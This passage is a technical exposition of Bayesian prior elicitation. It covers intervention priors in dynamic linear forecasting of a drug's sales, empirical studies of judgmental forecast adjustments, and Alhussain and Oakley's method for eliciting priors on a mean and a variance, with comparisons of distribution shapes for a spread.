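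This is the same precision-weighted average that combined the expert's 18 years with the customers' ages, applied to one observation at a time. The only change is that 5 is added to the variance each month, because the level drifts and old sales figures become out of date. With these variances, $A_t$ settles at 0.2 and $C_t$ at 20, so the standard deviation of the forecaster's belief about the level never falls below about 4.5 units.

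In the first month after the launch, $A_1$ is 0.8. Sales of 150 therefore raise the estimate from 130 to 146, and the experts' figure has a weight of one fifth in the new estimate. After the second month its weight is 11 per cent. Sales in the first nine months ranged from 128 to 154, and after the ninth month the estimate is 143 with a variance of about 20. The forecast for month ten is 143 units with a variance of $20 + 5 + 100 = 125$, or a standard deviation of 11.

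### Doubling the forecast before any new sales arrive

A competing drug, BURNIT, now leaves the market, and its patients need a replacement. KURIT's maker expects demand to rise by 100 per cent, or 143 units, but is very unsure of this figure. It therefore replaces the usual monthly drift of $N(0, 5)$ with $N(143, 900)$ for this one month. The variance of 900 gives a standard deviation of 30, so if the plausible range again spans four standard deviations, the expected gain is between 83 and 203 units, which an expert might round to 80 to 200.

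The means add, and so do the variances:

$$\mu_{10} \sim N(143 + 143,\; 20 + 900) = N(286, 920), \qquad Y_{10} \sim N(286, 1020).$$

The company now expects to sell 286 units, give or take 32. The larger variance also raises $A_{10}$ from 0.2 to $920/1020 \approx 0.9$. If sales are 326, the forecast was 40 units too low, and the estimated level rises by nine-tenths of that error, to 322, and its variance becomes 90.

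A forecaster who had ignored the withdrawal would have predicted 143 and missed by 183 units, more than 16 standard deviations. The usual weight of 0.2 would then raise the estimate only to 180. If sales stayed at 326, the estimates in the next two months would be 209 and 232, and the estimate would take 14 months in all to come within 10 units of the true figure. Throughout, the formula would still give a standard deviation of about 4.5 units for the level.

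The stated width matters just as much if the expert is wrong. Suppose most of BURNIT's patients switch to other drugs and KURIT sells only 150 units. The estimated level falls from 286 to 163 in one month if the width for the change is 30, but only to 244 if the width is 5, and the company would then keep making far too much of the drug.

The normal prior, with mean 143 and standard deviation 30, also gives a fall in demand a probability of only about one in a million. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* examined the withdrawal of the diet drugs Pondimin and Redux in September 1997 because of potentially fatal side effects. In theory, the remaining diet drugs could have gained patients or suffered from the bad publicity. More of their patients quit, but overall use of these drugs rose. The direction assumed for KURIT is thus plausible, but one in a million is too small a probability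 for an outcome that economists took seriously. To give a fall a 5 per cent chance, a normal prior centred at 143 would need a standard deviation of 87.

### Events whose effect nobody can predict

Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, sets out West and Harrison's general form of an intervention, in which the forecaster adds one number to the mean of the level and another to its variance. A forecaster who knows that an event will matter, but not in which direction, raises only the variance. The table applies this to KURIT. The first two rows are the cases above, and the last two show what would have happened if the company had known only that something was about to change.

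| Assumed change in the level | Sales forecast (standard deviation) | Weight on the new figure | Level after sales of 326 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event: N(0, 5) | 143 (11) | 0.20 | 180 (4.5) |
| Rival withdrawn: N(143, 900) | 286 (32) | 0.90 | 322 (9.5) |
| Unknown effect: N(0, 900) | 143 (32) | 0.90 | 308 (9.5) |
| Unknown effect: N(0, 20,000) | 143 (142) | 0.995 | 325 (10) |

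The expert's estimate of 143 extra units changes the estimated level by 143 units before the first month of sales, but by only 14 (322 against 308) after it. The estimate is therefore valuable mainly for the first forecast, which the company needs when it orders raw materials. With a very large variance, the estimate reaches the new level quickly, but the forecast is no help in planning production because two standard deviations either side of the last forecast run from −141 to 427 units.

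The variance of 20,000 comes from a second set of slides, *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models (DLM)* (2019), which follows the weights of broiler chickens through a change in production. The slides model the resulting change in weight as $N(70, 100)$ with prior knowledge and $N(0, 20000)$ without it. A retrospective analysis that used no prior knowledge estimated the rise at 75 grams, which is above the informed prior's mean by half that prior's standard deviation. This is a single teaching example, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such estimates usually are.

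Oakley's application lies between these two cases. Oakley forecasts the hourly urine output of patients after heart surgery to warn of kidney failure. When output is falling, a clinician may give a "fluid challenge" and expect output to rise. The hospital's data did not include the strength of the fluids, so Oakley left the mean unchanged and raised the variance. For one patient with an intervention at hour 70, the forecasts then quickly followed the new trend, while the unaltered model's forecasts did not recover. But the clinician expected a rise, and a change centred on zero makes a fall equally probable. A change with a modest positive mean and a large variance would have described the clinician's belief better.

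Raising the variance makes it easier to mistake one odd observation for a new level. If pharmacies had stocked up on KURIT in month ten, the estimate of 322 would be too high, and the next month's sales would correct only about half of the error. Oakley describes a different intervention for a reading that is probably a one-off, such as a spike from a blocked catheter. The forecaster gives that reading no weight, and can also raise the variance of the level in case the patient's condition has changed. In *Forecasting interrupted time series*, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar consider similar options for disruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic, including intervention models, highly adaptable models and treating the interrupted periods as missing data.

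### Stating a change or stating a new level

KURIT's maker gave a *relative* estimate by stating a change. It could instead have given an *absolute* estimate, that the new level would be 286 units, give or take 30. Both estimates put the new level at the same location, but with different widths, because only the relative estimate has to be added to a baseline and so includes any doubt about that baseline.

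The difference hardly matters for KURIT, because nine months of sales had reduced the uncertainty about the baseline to 4.5 units. The width is 30 for the absolute estimate and $\sqrt{900 + 20} \approx 30.3$ for the relative one. It would matter more if BURNIT had left just after the launch, when the company knew its own sales level only to within 20 units. With the other numbers unchanged, an absolute estimate would still have a width of 30, but a stated gain of 143 units would give a width of $\sqrt{900 + 400} \approx 36$.

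A change stated as a percentage is even more sensitive to error in the baseline. If demand doubles, each unit of error in the baseline becomes two units of error in the new level. An expert who expects a rise of 100 per cent, plus or minus 21 percentage points, has the same 30 units of doubt about the change, but the new level has a width of about 50 once the error in the baseline is included. The company's experts spoke of a 100 per cent increase, which the slides give as a fixed 143 units. This made little difference because the baseline was well known (the percentage version has a width of 31), but a facilitator should ask whether the expert means a percentage or a fixed amount before converting a percentage into units.

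Adding the variances also assumes that the expert's error about the change is independent of the error about the baseline. This assumption fails if the expert first estimated the new level and then subtracted current sales to get the change. The summed variance then wrongly includes uncertainty about the baseline. A facilitator can avoid the problem by asking how the expert arrived at the number and recording whichever quantity the expert estimated first.

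A relative estimate is easier for a pharmacist who has seen several drugs withdrawn and knows how much the remaining ones usually gain, but does not know how much KURIT sells. An absolute estimate is easier when something other than the baseline determines the outcome. If KURIT were the only treatment left, the company could estimate its sales by counting the patients who need it. The same applies to the web shop's campaign for young people, because the age of the people it attracts depends on the advertisements and not on the existing customers.

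A delay between the estimate and the event can also favour one form over the other. Suppose the company writes down its estimate six months before BURNIT leaves. KURIT's level will drift in the meantime, but a stated change can be applied to the level estimated from the latest sales. A stated level of 286 goes out of date if the expert reached it by doubling 143, but not if it came from a count of patients.

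### How well companies adjust their forecasts

The KURIT example shows how to use an expert's estimate but provides no evidence that such estimates are accurate. Companies produce a great deal of related evidence, because many use software to forecast demand for each product and then adjust some of the forecasts by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 cases covering 1,536 products. Each case consisted of the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales. The data came from three manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household products), which forecast monthly, and one retailer, which forecast weekly.

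Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production usually met to agree on the final figures, using information such as promotional plans and weather forecasts. The manufacturers adjusted between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts, depending on the company. The retailer adjusted 14 per cent in one product group and 8 per cent in the other. The table shows the errors before and after adjustment, as a percentage of actual sales. The means leave out the most extreme 2 per cent of values.

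| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

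Downward adjustments improved the forecasts at every company. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean, which suggests that many modest improvements were accompanied by some very large errors. The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the error, and half of them were in the wrong direction, since sales turned out lower than the software had predicted.

The final forecast was too high after 66 per cent of the manufacturers' upward adjustments and 83 per cent of the retailer's. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, also conclude that forecasters lean towards optimism, since upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction. The manufacturers were right to think that these products needed higher forecasts, because the software's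 median error was about 10 per cent too low. After adjustment it was about 9 per cent too high, so adjustments roughly half as large would have removed the bias. The software's median error for the retailer was already zero.

Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74 per cent of those above the median size were in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller ones. This gives some support for adjusting the forecast after a major event, such as a rival's withdrawal, and leaving it alone for minor news. But the upward bias also tended to grow with the size of the adjustment. A third of the adjustments that manufacturers made in the period after a wrong-direction one were also in the wrong direction, which suggests that the wrong-direction cases were not simply effects that arrived a month late.

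It is unclear how much of the optimism was sincere. Fildes and colleagues note that running out of stock and holding too much have different costs, which can make a biased forecast attractive. In an earlier study of a multinational company, 92 per cent of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. The forecasters in the four companies said they aimed for accuracy, but some people in the room were responsible for selling the products. A facilitator who wants a prior should therefore ask for it separately from any sales target.

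The data also do not identify the event behind each adjustment. Fildes and colleagues assume that staff raised a forecast because they had favourable news, but some may have distrusted the software. At the retailer, repeating the last observed sales figure was more accurate on average than the software's forecast, so distrust would have been reasonable. Laboratory studies reviewed by Fildes and colleagues separate the two motives better. People often adjust forecasts without any new information because they see patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept doing so even when a display showed that it was costing them money. Adjustments for a specific event, such as a promotion, usually improve accuracy if the information is reliable and the effect is large enough to stand out from the noise.

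None of these studies can show whether the forecasters knew how wrong they might be, because each final forecast is a single number. Someone who raised a forecast by 50 units and missed by 30 may have expected an error of about that size or been sure of being within 5. The errors still give a rough idea of how wide a prior should have been. If 34 per cent of upward adjustments go the wrong way, a normal distribution for the gap between actual sales and the software's forecast, centred on the adjustment, needs a standard deviation of about 2.5 times the adjustment. For the larger half of these adjustments, with 26 per cent wrong, it needs about 1.6 times. KURIT's maker used a standard deviation of 32 units for an adjustment of 143, or 0.22 times. A rival's withdrawal is a much clearer signal than most market news, and part of the companies' error was optimism, which is corrected more by lowering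 the prior's location than by widening it. Even so, the gap is so large that a facilitator should ask what makes this estimate so much better than the usual one.

A single number can also hide the forecaster's doubt. Fildes and colleagues use the size of an adjustment as a proxy for the reliability of the information, reasoning that people who are unsure hedge by adjusting less. Raising a forecast by 10 per cent might then mean that the forecaster confidently expects a 10 per cent increase in sales, or that a promotion that would increase sales by 30 per cent has a one-in-three chance of going ahead. A company can tell these apart only if it records the event's probability and a range for its effect. It can then later count how often sales fell inside the range.

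## Page translation times: a prior for a mean and for a variance

KURIT's forecasters assumed a known monthly scatter of 10 units, and the web shop's calculations assumed a known standard deviation of 5 years. When the spread is unknown, the expert has to supply a prior for it as well as for the mean. Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, describe a method for this and try it with a translator, who estimated how long he would take to translate pages of Lajos Egri's *The Art of Creative Writing* from English into Arabic. The feature is the time per page, with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The example involves no event, because the translator was describing his ordinary pace.

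### Why the variance needs an indirect question

Most people can say roughly how long they spend on an average page, but they have no everyday experience of squared minutes, the unit of the variance $\sigma^2$. Alhussain and Oakley therefore ask experts about the mean directly but expect few to be willing to judge a variance.

Earlier methods avoided the problem in two ways, and Kadane and colleagues used both in 1980. In one, the predictive question, the expert gives quantiles for a single future observation and the facilitator works back from them to the variance. This works only if the expert allows for doubt about $\sigma$ while thinking about one page. Alhussain and Oakley suspect that people instead settle on a likely value of $\sigma$ and answer as if it were correct.

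As with the question about the next customer's age, even a perfect answer would reveal very little about how much the translator doubts $\sigma$. If he knew that $\sigma$ was 8.9 minutes, he should say that one page in forty will take at least 17.5 minutes longer than average. If he had as much doubt about $\sigma$ as he first expressed, he should say 17.9 minutes, only about 20 seconds more.

The other way is to show the expert made-up data and see how far the expert's opinion moves. Elfadaly and Garthwaite develop this method in *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models*. The expert first states a median for the size of the difference between two similar cases, such as the translation times of two pages. For a normal distribution this median is 0.95 standard deviations, so a median of 10 minutes implies a standard deviation of about 10.5 minutes. The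 software then invents a difference half as large as the stated median and asks for a revised median. A large revision means the expert was not very sure. The software repeats this with sets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 invented differences and averages the five results. Elfadaly and Garthwaite added the larger sets partly because some experts had dismissed a single invented value as too trivial to change their minds.

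Alhussain and Oakley doubt that experts treat invented data as they would real data. They also doubt that anyone weighs prior knowledge against data as Bayes' rule requires, citing evidence that people pay too little attention to sample size. If they are right, the size of the revision depends on how the expert reacts to made-up numbers as well as on how sure the expert was. These objections don't apply to the opening question about two pages, which a facilitator could use with any method to get a first estimate of the spread.

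### From six answers to two priors

The translator gave six numbers, in three pairs.

| Question | Answers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What are the shortest and longest plausible times for any page? | 5 and 70 minutes | Limits for the graphs and a guide to the interval in the last question |
| What are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the average time? | 30 and 40 minutes | $\mu \sim N(35,\ 9.24)$ |
| If the average is 35 minutes, what share of pages will take between 35 and 45? (5th and 95th percentiles) | 33% and 40% | $\sigma^2 \sim IG(31.5,\ 2514)$ |

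The prior for the mean, the simpler of the two, is a normal distribution. Its 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so it is centred at 35 minutes with a standard deviation of $10/(2 \times 1.645) = 3.04$ minutes. Its variance is 9.24. The facilitator told the translator that this prior has 1st and 99th percentiles of 28 and 42 minutes, and he accepted those values. The facilitator also asked whether someone equally expert might put the average at 20 or 50 minutes, and the translator said this would surprise him.

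O'Hagan prefers quartiles. Alhussain and Oakley acknowledge that calibration studies tend to find worse performance with more extreme percentiles, but in their experience experts find moderate percentiles harder to judge, and they chose the questions the expert was comfortable answering. This may have made the answers somewhat less accurate.

For the spread, the facilitator asked the translator to suppose that the average really was 35 minutes. Half of the pages then take longer than 35. If the pages are much alike, nearly all of that half will be finished within 45 minutes, and if they vary a lot, many will not. The share of pages in the interval therefore determines the spread. Write $\theta$ for the share, $c$ for the length of the interval and $\Phi(z)$ for the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Then

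$$\theta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma = \frac{c}{\Phi^{-1}(\theta + \tfrac{1}{2})}.$$

With $c = 10$, a share of 40 per cent gives $\sigma = 10/1.28 = 7.8$ minutes, and a share of 33 per cent gives $10/0.95 = 10.5$. A larger share means a smaller spread, so the 95th percentile of the share becomes the 5th percentile of the spread. (The paper's worked formula uses one third instead of 33 per cent, which gives 10.3, but its fitted prior matches 33 per cent.)

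The last step turns these two percentiles into a distribution. Alhussain and Oakley use the *inverse gamma*, which describes a variance whose reciprocal, the precision, has a gamma distribution. Its density is

$$p(\sigma^2) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,(\sigma^2)^{-(a+1)}\,e^{-b/\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 > 0,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The computer searches for the values of $a$ and $b$ that best reproduce the two percentiles. It found $a = 31.5$ and $b = 2514$, which put the median of $\sigma$ at about 9 minutes.

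Alhussain and Oakley concede that supposing an average of 35 minutes is itself a hypothetical. But 35 was the translator's own best estimate, so he didn't have to imagine anything he found implausible.

The formulas assume that page times are normally distributed, and the translator expected them to be symmetrical around the average. Alhussain and Oakley suggest working with the logarithm for a lopsided feature, such as the number of page visits, and with the logit, $\log\{x/(1-x)\}$, for a feature that must lie between 0 and 1. In these cases the expert judges the median, because the average of a lopsided population is hard to picture. The expert gives at least three quantiles for the median, because their uncertainty about it may be lopsided too.

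### How long the interval should be

In theory any $c$ gives the same prior, but people round their answers, and rounding does more damage with some intervals than with others. To see how much more, Alhussain and Oakley look at the logarithm of $\sigma$. Their printed formula lacks a logarithm on its second term. It should read

$$\log \sigma = \log c - \log \Phi^{-1}(\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

The slope of this curve shows by what percentage $\sigma$ changes when the expert's answer changes by one percentage point. The change is smallest, at 4.1 per cent, when the share is 34 per cent. It stays below 6 per cent for shares between 20 and 45 per cent, but is about 10 per cent at a share of 10 per cent and 16 per cent at a share of 49 per cent. The expert's answers should therefore fall between 20 and 45 per cent. (The paper's text says "outside this interval", but the caption of its graph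 and the calculation both require the opposite.)

A share of 34 per cent corresponds to an interval exactly one standard deviation long. The facilitator can't choose this length because $\sigma$ is unknown. Alhussain and Oakley recommend a third of the distance from the expert's central estimate to the upper bound, which works well if experts put their upper bound about three standard deviations above the average. For the translator, this gives $(70 - 35)/3 = 11.7$ minutes, close to the 10 that the facilitator used. Half the distance would have been 17.5 minutes, and the translator might then have felt sure that the share was almost 50 per cent. The facilitator should explain the rule for choosing $c$ during training, so that the expert doesn't take the interval as a hint.

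Alhussain and Oakley (2020), in *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, let the expert choose an interval with a practical meaning. Their fictitious example is a drug that lowers a marker of inflammation by 0.4 on average, where a reduction of less than 0.2 is of no use to a patient. The expert is asked what proportion of patients would not benefit even though the drug works on average, which is easier to understand than a question about an arbitrary interval. But the example's answers of 20 and 40 per cent give a spread anywhere from 0.24 to 0.8. An answer of 40 per cent leaves only 10 per cent of patients between 0.2 and 0.4, so a small change in the answer has a large effect on the spread. Raising it to 42 per cent would move the upper value from 0.8 to 1.0. A meaningful interval can therefore be a poor one for measuring the spread, and the facilitator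 may need to try a second.

### Feedback, revision and what the final prior claims

A translator can't interpret a pair of parameters such as 31.5 and 2514, so the facilitator showed him what the priors implied about page times. The computer drew 300 pairs of a mean and a variance from the two priors. Each pair describes one possible population of page times, and for each population the computer calculated how long the fifth quickest and the fifth slowest page in a hundred would take.

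According to the paper, the 90 per cent intervals were 12 to 23 minutes for the fifth quickest page and 47 to 58 minutes for the fifth slowest. The translator thought the times for the quick page were too long, so he adjusted his answers until he was satisfied with the feedback. His final shares of 30 and 35 per cent put $\sigma$ between 9.6 and 11.9 minutes, and the fitted prior became $IG(62.8,\ 7114)$.

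The printed intervals cannot be the ones he objected to, and the paper has apparently printed the final intervals in their place. The first pair of priors implies about 15 to 26 minutes for the quick page and 44 to 55 for the slow one, while the revised pair implies 12 to 23 and 47 to 58. The revision still makes sense, because a larger spread makes the quickest pages quicker.

But the revision did something else that the translator may not have intended. His complaint concerned the location of the prior for $\sigma$, which rose from about 9.0 to 10.7 minutes. The range of shares also shrank from seven percentage points to five, so the new prior expresses less doubt. The inverse gamma's update rule shows by how much. If the mean is known, observing $n$ pages whose squared deviations from it add up to $S$ changes the prior to

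$$\sigma^2 \sim IG\!\left(a + \frac{n}{2},\; b + \frac{S}{2}\right).$$

Each page adds one half to $a$, so a prior is equivalent to $2a$ observed pages. The first prior was equivalent to 63 pages and the revised one to 126, although the translator had timed no pages in between. Elfadaly and Garthwaite limit an expert's prior to the equivalent of 50 observations.

The prior for the mean, by contrast, carries only as much information as about 12 timed pages ($10.7^2/9.24$). Someone who had timed 12 pages would know the spread to within about 20 per cent, whereas the final prior puts it within about 6 per cent. This difference could be reasonable if page times vary equally in every book while the average differs from book to book. It could also mean that the translator didn't realise how much he was claiming when he chose 35 per cent instead of 37. Alhussain and Oakley don't make this comparison,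 but a facilitator could make it in a minute and ask the expert to explain the difference.

Alhussain and Oakley describe another check in their paper on trials. A prior that makes patients too similar implies that a tiny trial could settle whether the drug works. If the prior says that 5 to 10 per cent of patients fail to benefit, instead of 20 to 40 per cent, a trial with one patient per group would have a 41 per cent chance of leaving the planners at least 95 per cent sure either way. Few doctors would believe that, so the planners should revisit the prior.

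The translator needed a lot of preparation. The facilitator explained probability, the purpose of elicitation and common biases such as anchoring, in which people start from one number and adjust it too little. The translator then practised on the distance from a university building in Sheffield to the centre of Manchester, the monthly rent of one-bedroom properties in Sheffield, and the hourly prices of Saudi translators, using the full method for the last two. Even so, Alhussain and Oakley report that "the task was not easy for the expert" and that he needed several practice elicitations before he felt comfortable, and they think some difficulty is unavoidable.

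The translator agreed that the final distributions described his beliefs, which shows that a trained person can complete the procedure and notice a result that looks wrong. Nobody reports having timed him afterwards, so the case provides no evidence that the beliefs were accurate. He was also judging his own work, with which he had far more experience than a marketing manager has with a new campaign. The method comes from Alhussain's doctoral thesis, *Eliciting Beliefs About Uncertain Population Means and Variances* (2014), which says that a real exercise serves to "illustrate and validate" it, but "validate" is too strong for the translation case. Experiments that compare people's judgements of variation with known data are a better test of accuracy.

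### Whether the mean and the spread are independent

The method treats the two priors as independent, so learning the true average would not change the translator's opinion of the spread. Kadane and colleagues instead used the conjugate prior, which imposes a link between the mean and the spread, but nobody asks the expert whether that link is real.

Alhussain and Oakley argue that treating the mean and variance as independent becomes more reasonable as the expert knows more. Their example is a runner's times over 5 kilometres. Someone who knows nothing about the runner might find any average between 15 minutes and an hour plausible, and would expect a fast runner's times to vary less. A coach who knows the runner considers only a narrow range of averages, and the expected variation hardly changes within that range.

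The translator's range for the average, 30 to 40 minutes, is not especially narrow. Suppose he believed that the spread is always about 31 per cent of the average, so that a slower translator's times vary more. With the same doubt about the average and the same relative doubt about the spread, the fifth slowest page would then take between 45 and 60 minutes instead of 47 to 58, and the fifth quickest between 14 and 20 instead of 12 to 23. The facilitator can find out whether he believes this by asking if he would change his answer about the spread were the average to turn out to be 40 minutes.

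Working on a logarithmic scale often deals with the problem automatically. A constant spread in the logarithm means that the spread in the original units grows with the typical value (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020, *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*).

### Shapes for a prior on a spread

If an expert estimates the spread of customers' ages at 5 years with a prior width of 3, a normal prior puts 4.8 per cent of its probability on negative values, which are impossible for a spread. With a width of half a year, as in the earlier web shop example, that probability is negligible. For wider priors, the analyst needs a distribution confined to positive values.

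The main candidates differ in how many numbers the expert has to give. The inverse gamma and the lognormal (a distribution whose logarithm is normal) each need two. The *half-normal*, the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero, needs one, as does the *exponential*, whose density falls from a peak at zero at a constant rate. *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) shows how to set an exponential prior from a single statement about its tail. *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) asks for a value $U$ that the spread will probably not exceed and for the probability $\alpha$ that it does. The rate is then

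$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{U}.$$

If the expert gives a 5 per cent chance that the spread exceeds 15 years, the rate is $-\ln(0.05)/15 = 0.20$ and the expected spread is 5 years. If the expert instead states only an expected spread of 5 years, the prior is almost the same. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) recommends the exponential when only the expected value is given, because it has the highest entropy, and in that sense involves the fewest assumptions, of all distributions for a positive quantity with a given mean.

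The next table compares the shapes. Every shape except the normal has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 15 years, and the lognormal and the inverse gamma also have a median of 5 years.

| Prior for the spread | Median | Chance it is below 2 years | Chance it exceeds 15 | Chance it exceeds 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, location 5, width 3 | 5.0 | 16% (4.8% below zero) | 0.04% | almost none |
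| Half-normal, scale 7.65 | 5.2 | 21% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Exponential, rate 0.20 | 3.5 | 33% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Lognormal | 5.0 | 9% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Inverse gamma for the variance | 5.0 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.9% |

The exponential gives a one-in-three chance that customers' ages differ by less than 2 years, which no shop manager would believe. Its peak at zero is better suited to *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several studies. There, the spread is how much a treatment's true effect varies between studies. It may well be zero, since studies give different results by chance even when the true effect is the same. *Penalising model component complexity* recommends a prior that favours zero in such cases until the data show otherwise, and criticises the usual gamma priors on the precision because they give zero spread no support.

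For the same reason, *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) calls the half-normal probably the most common choice and the inverse gamma usually inappropriate. But Röver and colleagues explain that the inverse gamma is a natural prior for the variance of directly observed values, because two unequal values prove that the variance isn't zero. The translator knew that some pages take longer than others, so he lost nothing by excluding zero from his prior. A half-normal or an exponential would have ignored much of what he knew.

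The choice between the inverse gamma and the lognormal matters little when the expert's two percentiles are close together. Fitted to the translator's first answers, the inverse gamma puts the 99th percentile of $\sigma$ at 11.2 minutes and the lognormal puts it at 11.1. Oakley (2024), in *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, documents software that fits both (the inverse gamma as a gamma distribution for the precision). The software doesn't name a best fit, because two answers aren't enough to tell which two-parameter distribution is better. When the answers are as vague as those in the table, the two distributions do differ, and the facilitator should ask a third question, such as how likely the spread is to be below 2 years.

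The worked example for *elicito* gives the standard deviation a half-normal prior, and *bayprior* offers six families, including the gamma, lognormal, exponential and Weibull. The software will fit whichever family the user selects, so the user has to know whether a spread near zero is believable.

The feature's range limits its standard deviation, which gives another check on the prior's upper tail. If all pages take between 5 and 70 minutes, the standard deviation cannot exceed 32.5 minutes, the value it would have if half of the pages took 5 minutes and half took 70. If times were spread evenly across that range, it would be 18.8 minutes. Röver and colleagues suggest using such limits to judge whether a prior is sensible. They also show how heavy the tails of some priors are. The half-Cauchy distribution, a popular choice in meta-analysis, has a 95th percentile 12.7 times its median, so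 with a median of 5 years it would give a 5 per cent chance that customers' ages have a standard deviation above 63 years.

### When an event changes the spread

Suppose that the publisher now gives the translator a book that mixes plain prose with verse, and he says that "the spread will rise by 20 to 50 per cent". The numbers in this example are made up. If the facilitator reads the two figures as 5th and 95th percentiles, the new spread divided by the old one is a ratio $r$ between 1.2 and 1.5. A ratio has to be positive and acts by multiplication, so its logarithm is the natural scale for a normal prior. This makes the ratio itself lognormal, with

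$$\text{median} = \sqrt{1.2 \times 1.5} = 1.34, \qquad \text{log-width} = \frac{\ln 1.5 - \ln 1.2}{2 \times 1.645} = 0.068.$$

The *log-width* is the standard deviation of $\ln r$. A log-width this small is close to the relative uncertainty in $r$, so the translator is claiming to know the ratio to within about 7 per cent. *Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models* (2022) uses the same construction to compare two groups. It places normal priors on the differences between them on the logarithmic scale, then exponentiates those differences to get the ratio of the groups' standard deviations.

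As with KURIT's relative estimate, the prior for the new spread must also include uncertainty about the old one. The translator's final prior for $\sigma$ had a median of 10.7 minutes and a log-width of about 0.063. Multiplying the medians gives a median of 14.4 minutes for the new spread, and if the two errors are independent, the log-widths combine as $\sqrt{0.063^2 + 0.068^2} = 0.093$. The 5th and 95th percentiles are then 12.3 and 16.7 minutes. Multiplying 10.7 by 1.2 and 1.5 would give a range of 12.8 to 16.1 minutes, which is too narrow.

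The facilitator must check that by "spread" the translator means the standard deviation. If he was thinking of the variance, a rise of 50 per cent raises the standard deviation by only 22 per cent. He may also have had no statistical quantity in mind, only a feeling that the pages would be "a third more varied". The facilitator can restate the claim for him as shares of pages. At a spread of 10.7 minutes, 32 per cent of pages take up to 10 minutes longer than the average. A 20 per cent rise in the spread lowers that share to 28 per cent, and a 50 per cent rise lowers it to 23 per cent. If those shares look wrong to the translator, he should change the ratio. Verse would probably raise the average as well, so the facilitator should first ask for the new average and start the interval there.

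The same question comes up in clinical trials, because the treated patients may vary more or less than the untreated ones. Alhussain and Oakley list four options for the untreated group's variance: taking it from old data, assuming it equals the treated group's, giving it an independent prior of the same form, or eliciting a separate prior. They expect most people to use old data, which is also the obvious choice for the spread before an event. They also mention a fifth option, linking the two variances so that learning about one informs the other, but think this would make the expert's task considerably harder. A prior on the ratio is a simple way to link them. If new records show that the old spread was 12 minutes instead of 10.7, the estimate of the new book's spread rises in proportion, without another interview.

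*Default Bayes Factors for Testing the (In)equality of Several Population Variances* (Dablander, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2020) also treats the ratio of standard deviations as the more intuitive quantity to ask about. Its prior has a single parameter, $\alpha$, and a value of 4.5 gives a probability of about 95 per cent that neither standard deviation is more than twice the other. The prior treats a doubling and a halving as equally likely, so it suits a researcher who doesn't know which group varies more, but not an expert who expects an event to increase the spread.

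Dablander and colleagues handle a directional belief by cutting off half of the distribution. In their example, a regulator requires a device for measuring pollutants in fish to have a standard deviation of at most 0.32, and the makers are 50 per cent sure that their device's is at most half that. Seven readings gave a standard deviation of 0.22. The Bayes factor between "exactly 0.32" and the makers' prior was 1.04, so the readings favoured neither. Seven readings determine a standard deviation only to within about 29 per cent. The web shop would face the same difficulty in the first days of a campaign.

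### Judging a range instead

Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2018), in *Incorporating Genuine Prior Information about Between-Study Heterogeneity*, infer a standard deviation from a range. They needed a prior for how much a treatment's effect varies between studies, because a handful of studies is too few to estimate it well. They reviewed submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which appraises treatments for the health service in England. Twenty-four submissions compared a network of treatments using only a model that assumes no variation between studies, and 17 of them gave a lack of data as the reason, which doesn't justify that assumption.

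Their expert considers $R$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest treatment effect that could arise across a set of studies. The facilitator takes "largest" and "smallest" to mean the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles. On a logarithmic scale these lie 3.92 standard deviations apart if the effects are normally distributed, so the standard deviation $\tau$ of the logarithms is

$$\tau = \frac{\ln R}{3.92}.$$

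The questions come in three stages, and the expert can stop at any of them. The expert first says whether the effects could be identical in all studies. If not, the expert names a maximum for $R$. A maximum of 10, for instance, limits $\tau$ to 0.59, and the analyst can then truncate a published prior at that value. An expert who can say more distributes 20 chips, each worth 5 per cent, over equal bins between 1 and the maximum, and the software fits a gamma or lognormal distribution to $R - 1$. The software then reports the chances of low, moderate and high variation between studies. In the illustration, the chips implied chances of 3, 87 and 10 per cent, respectively.

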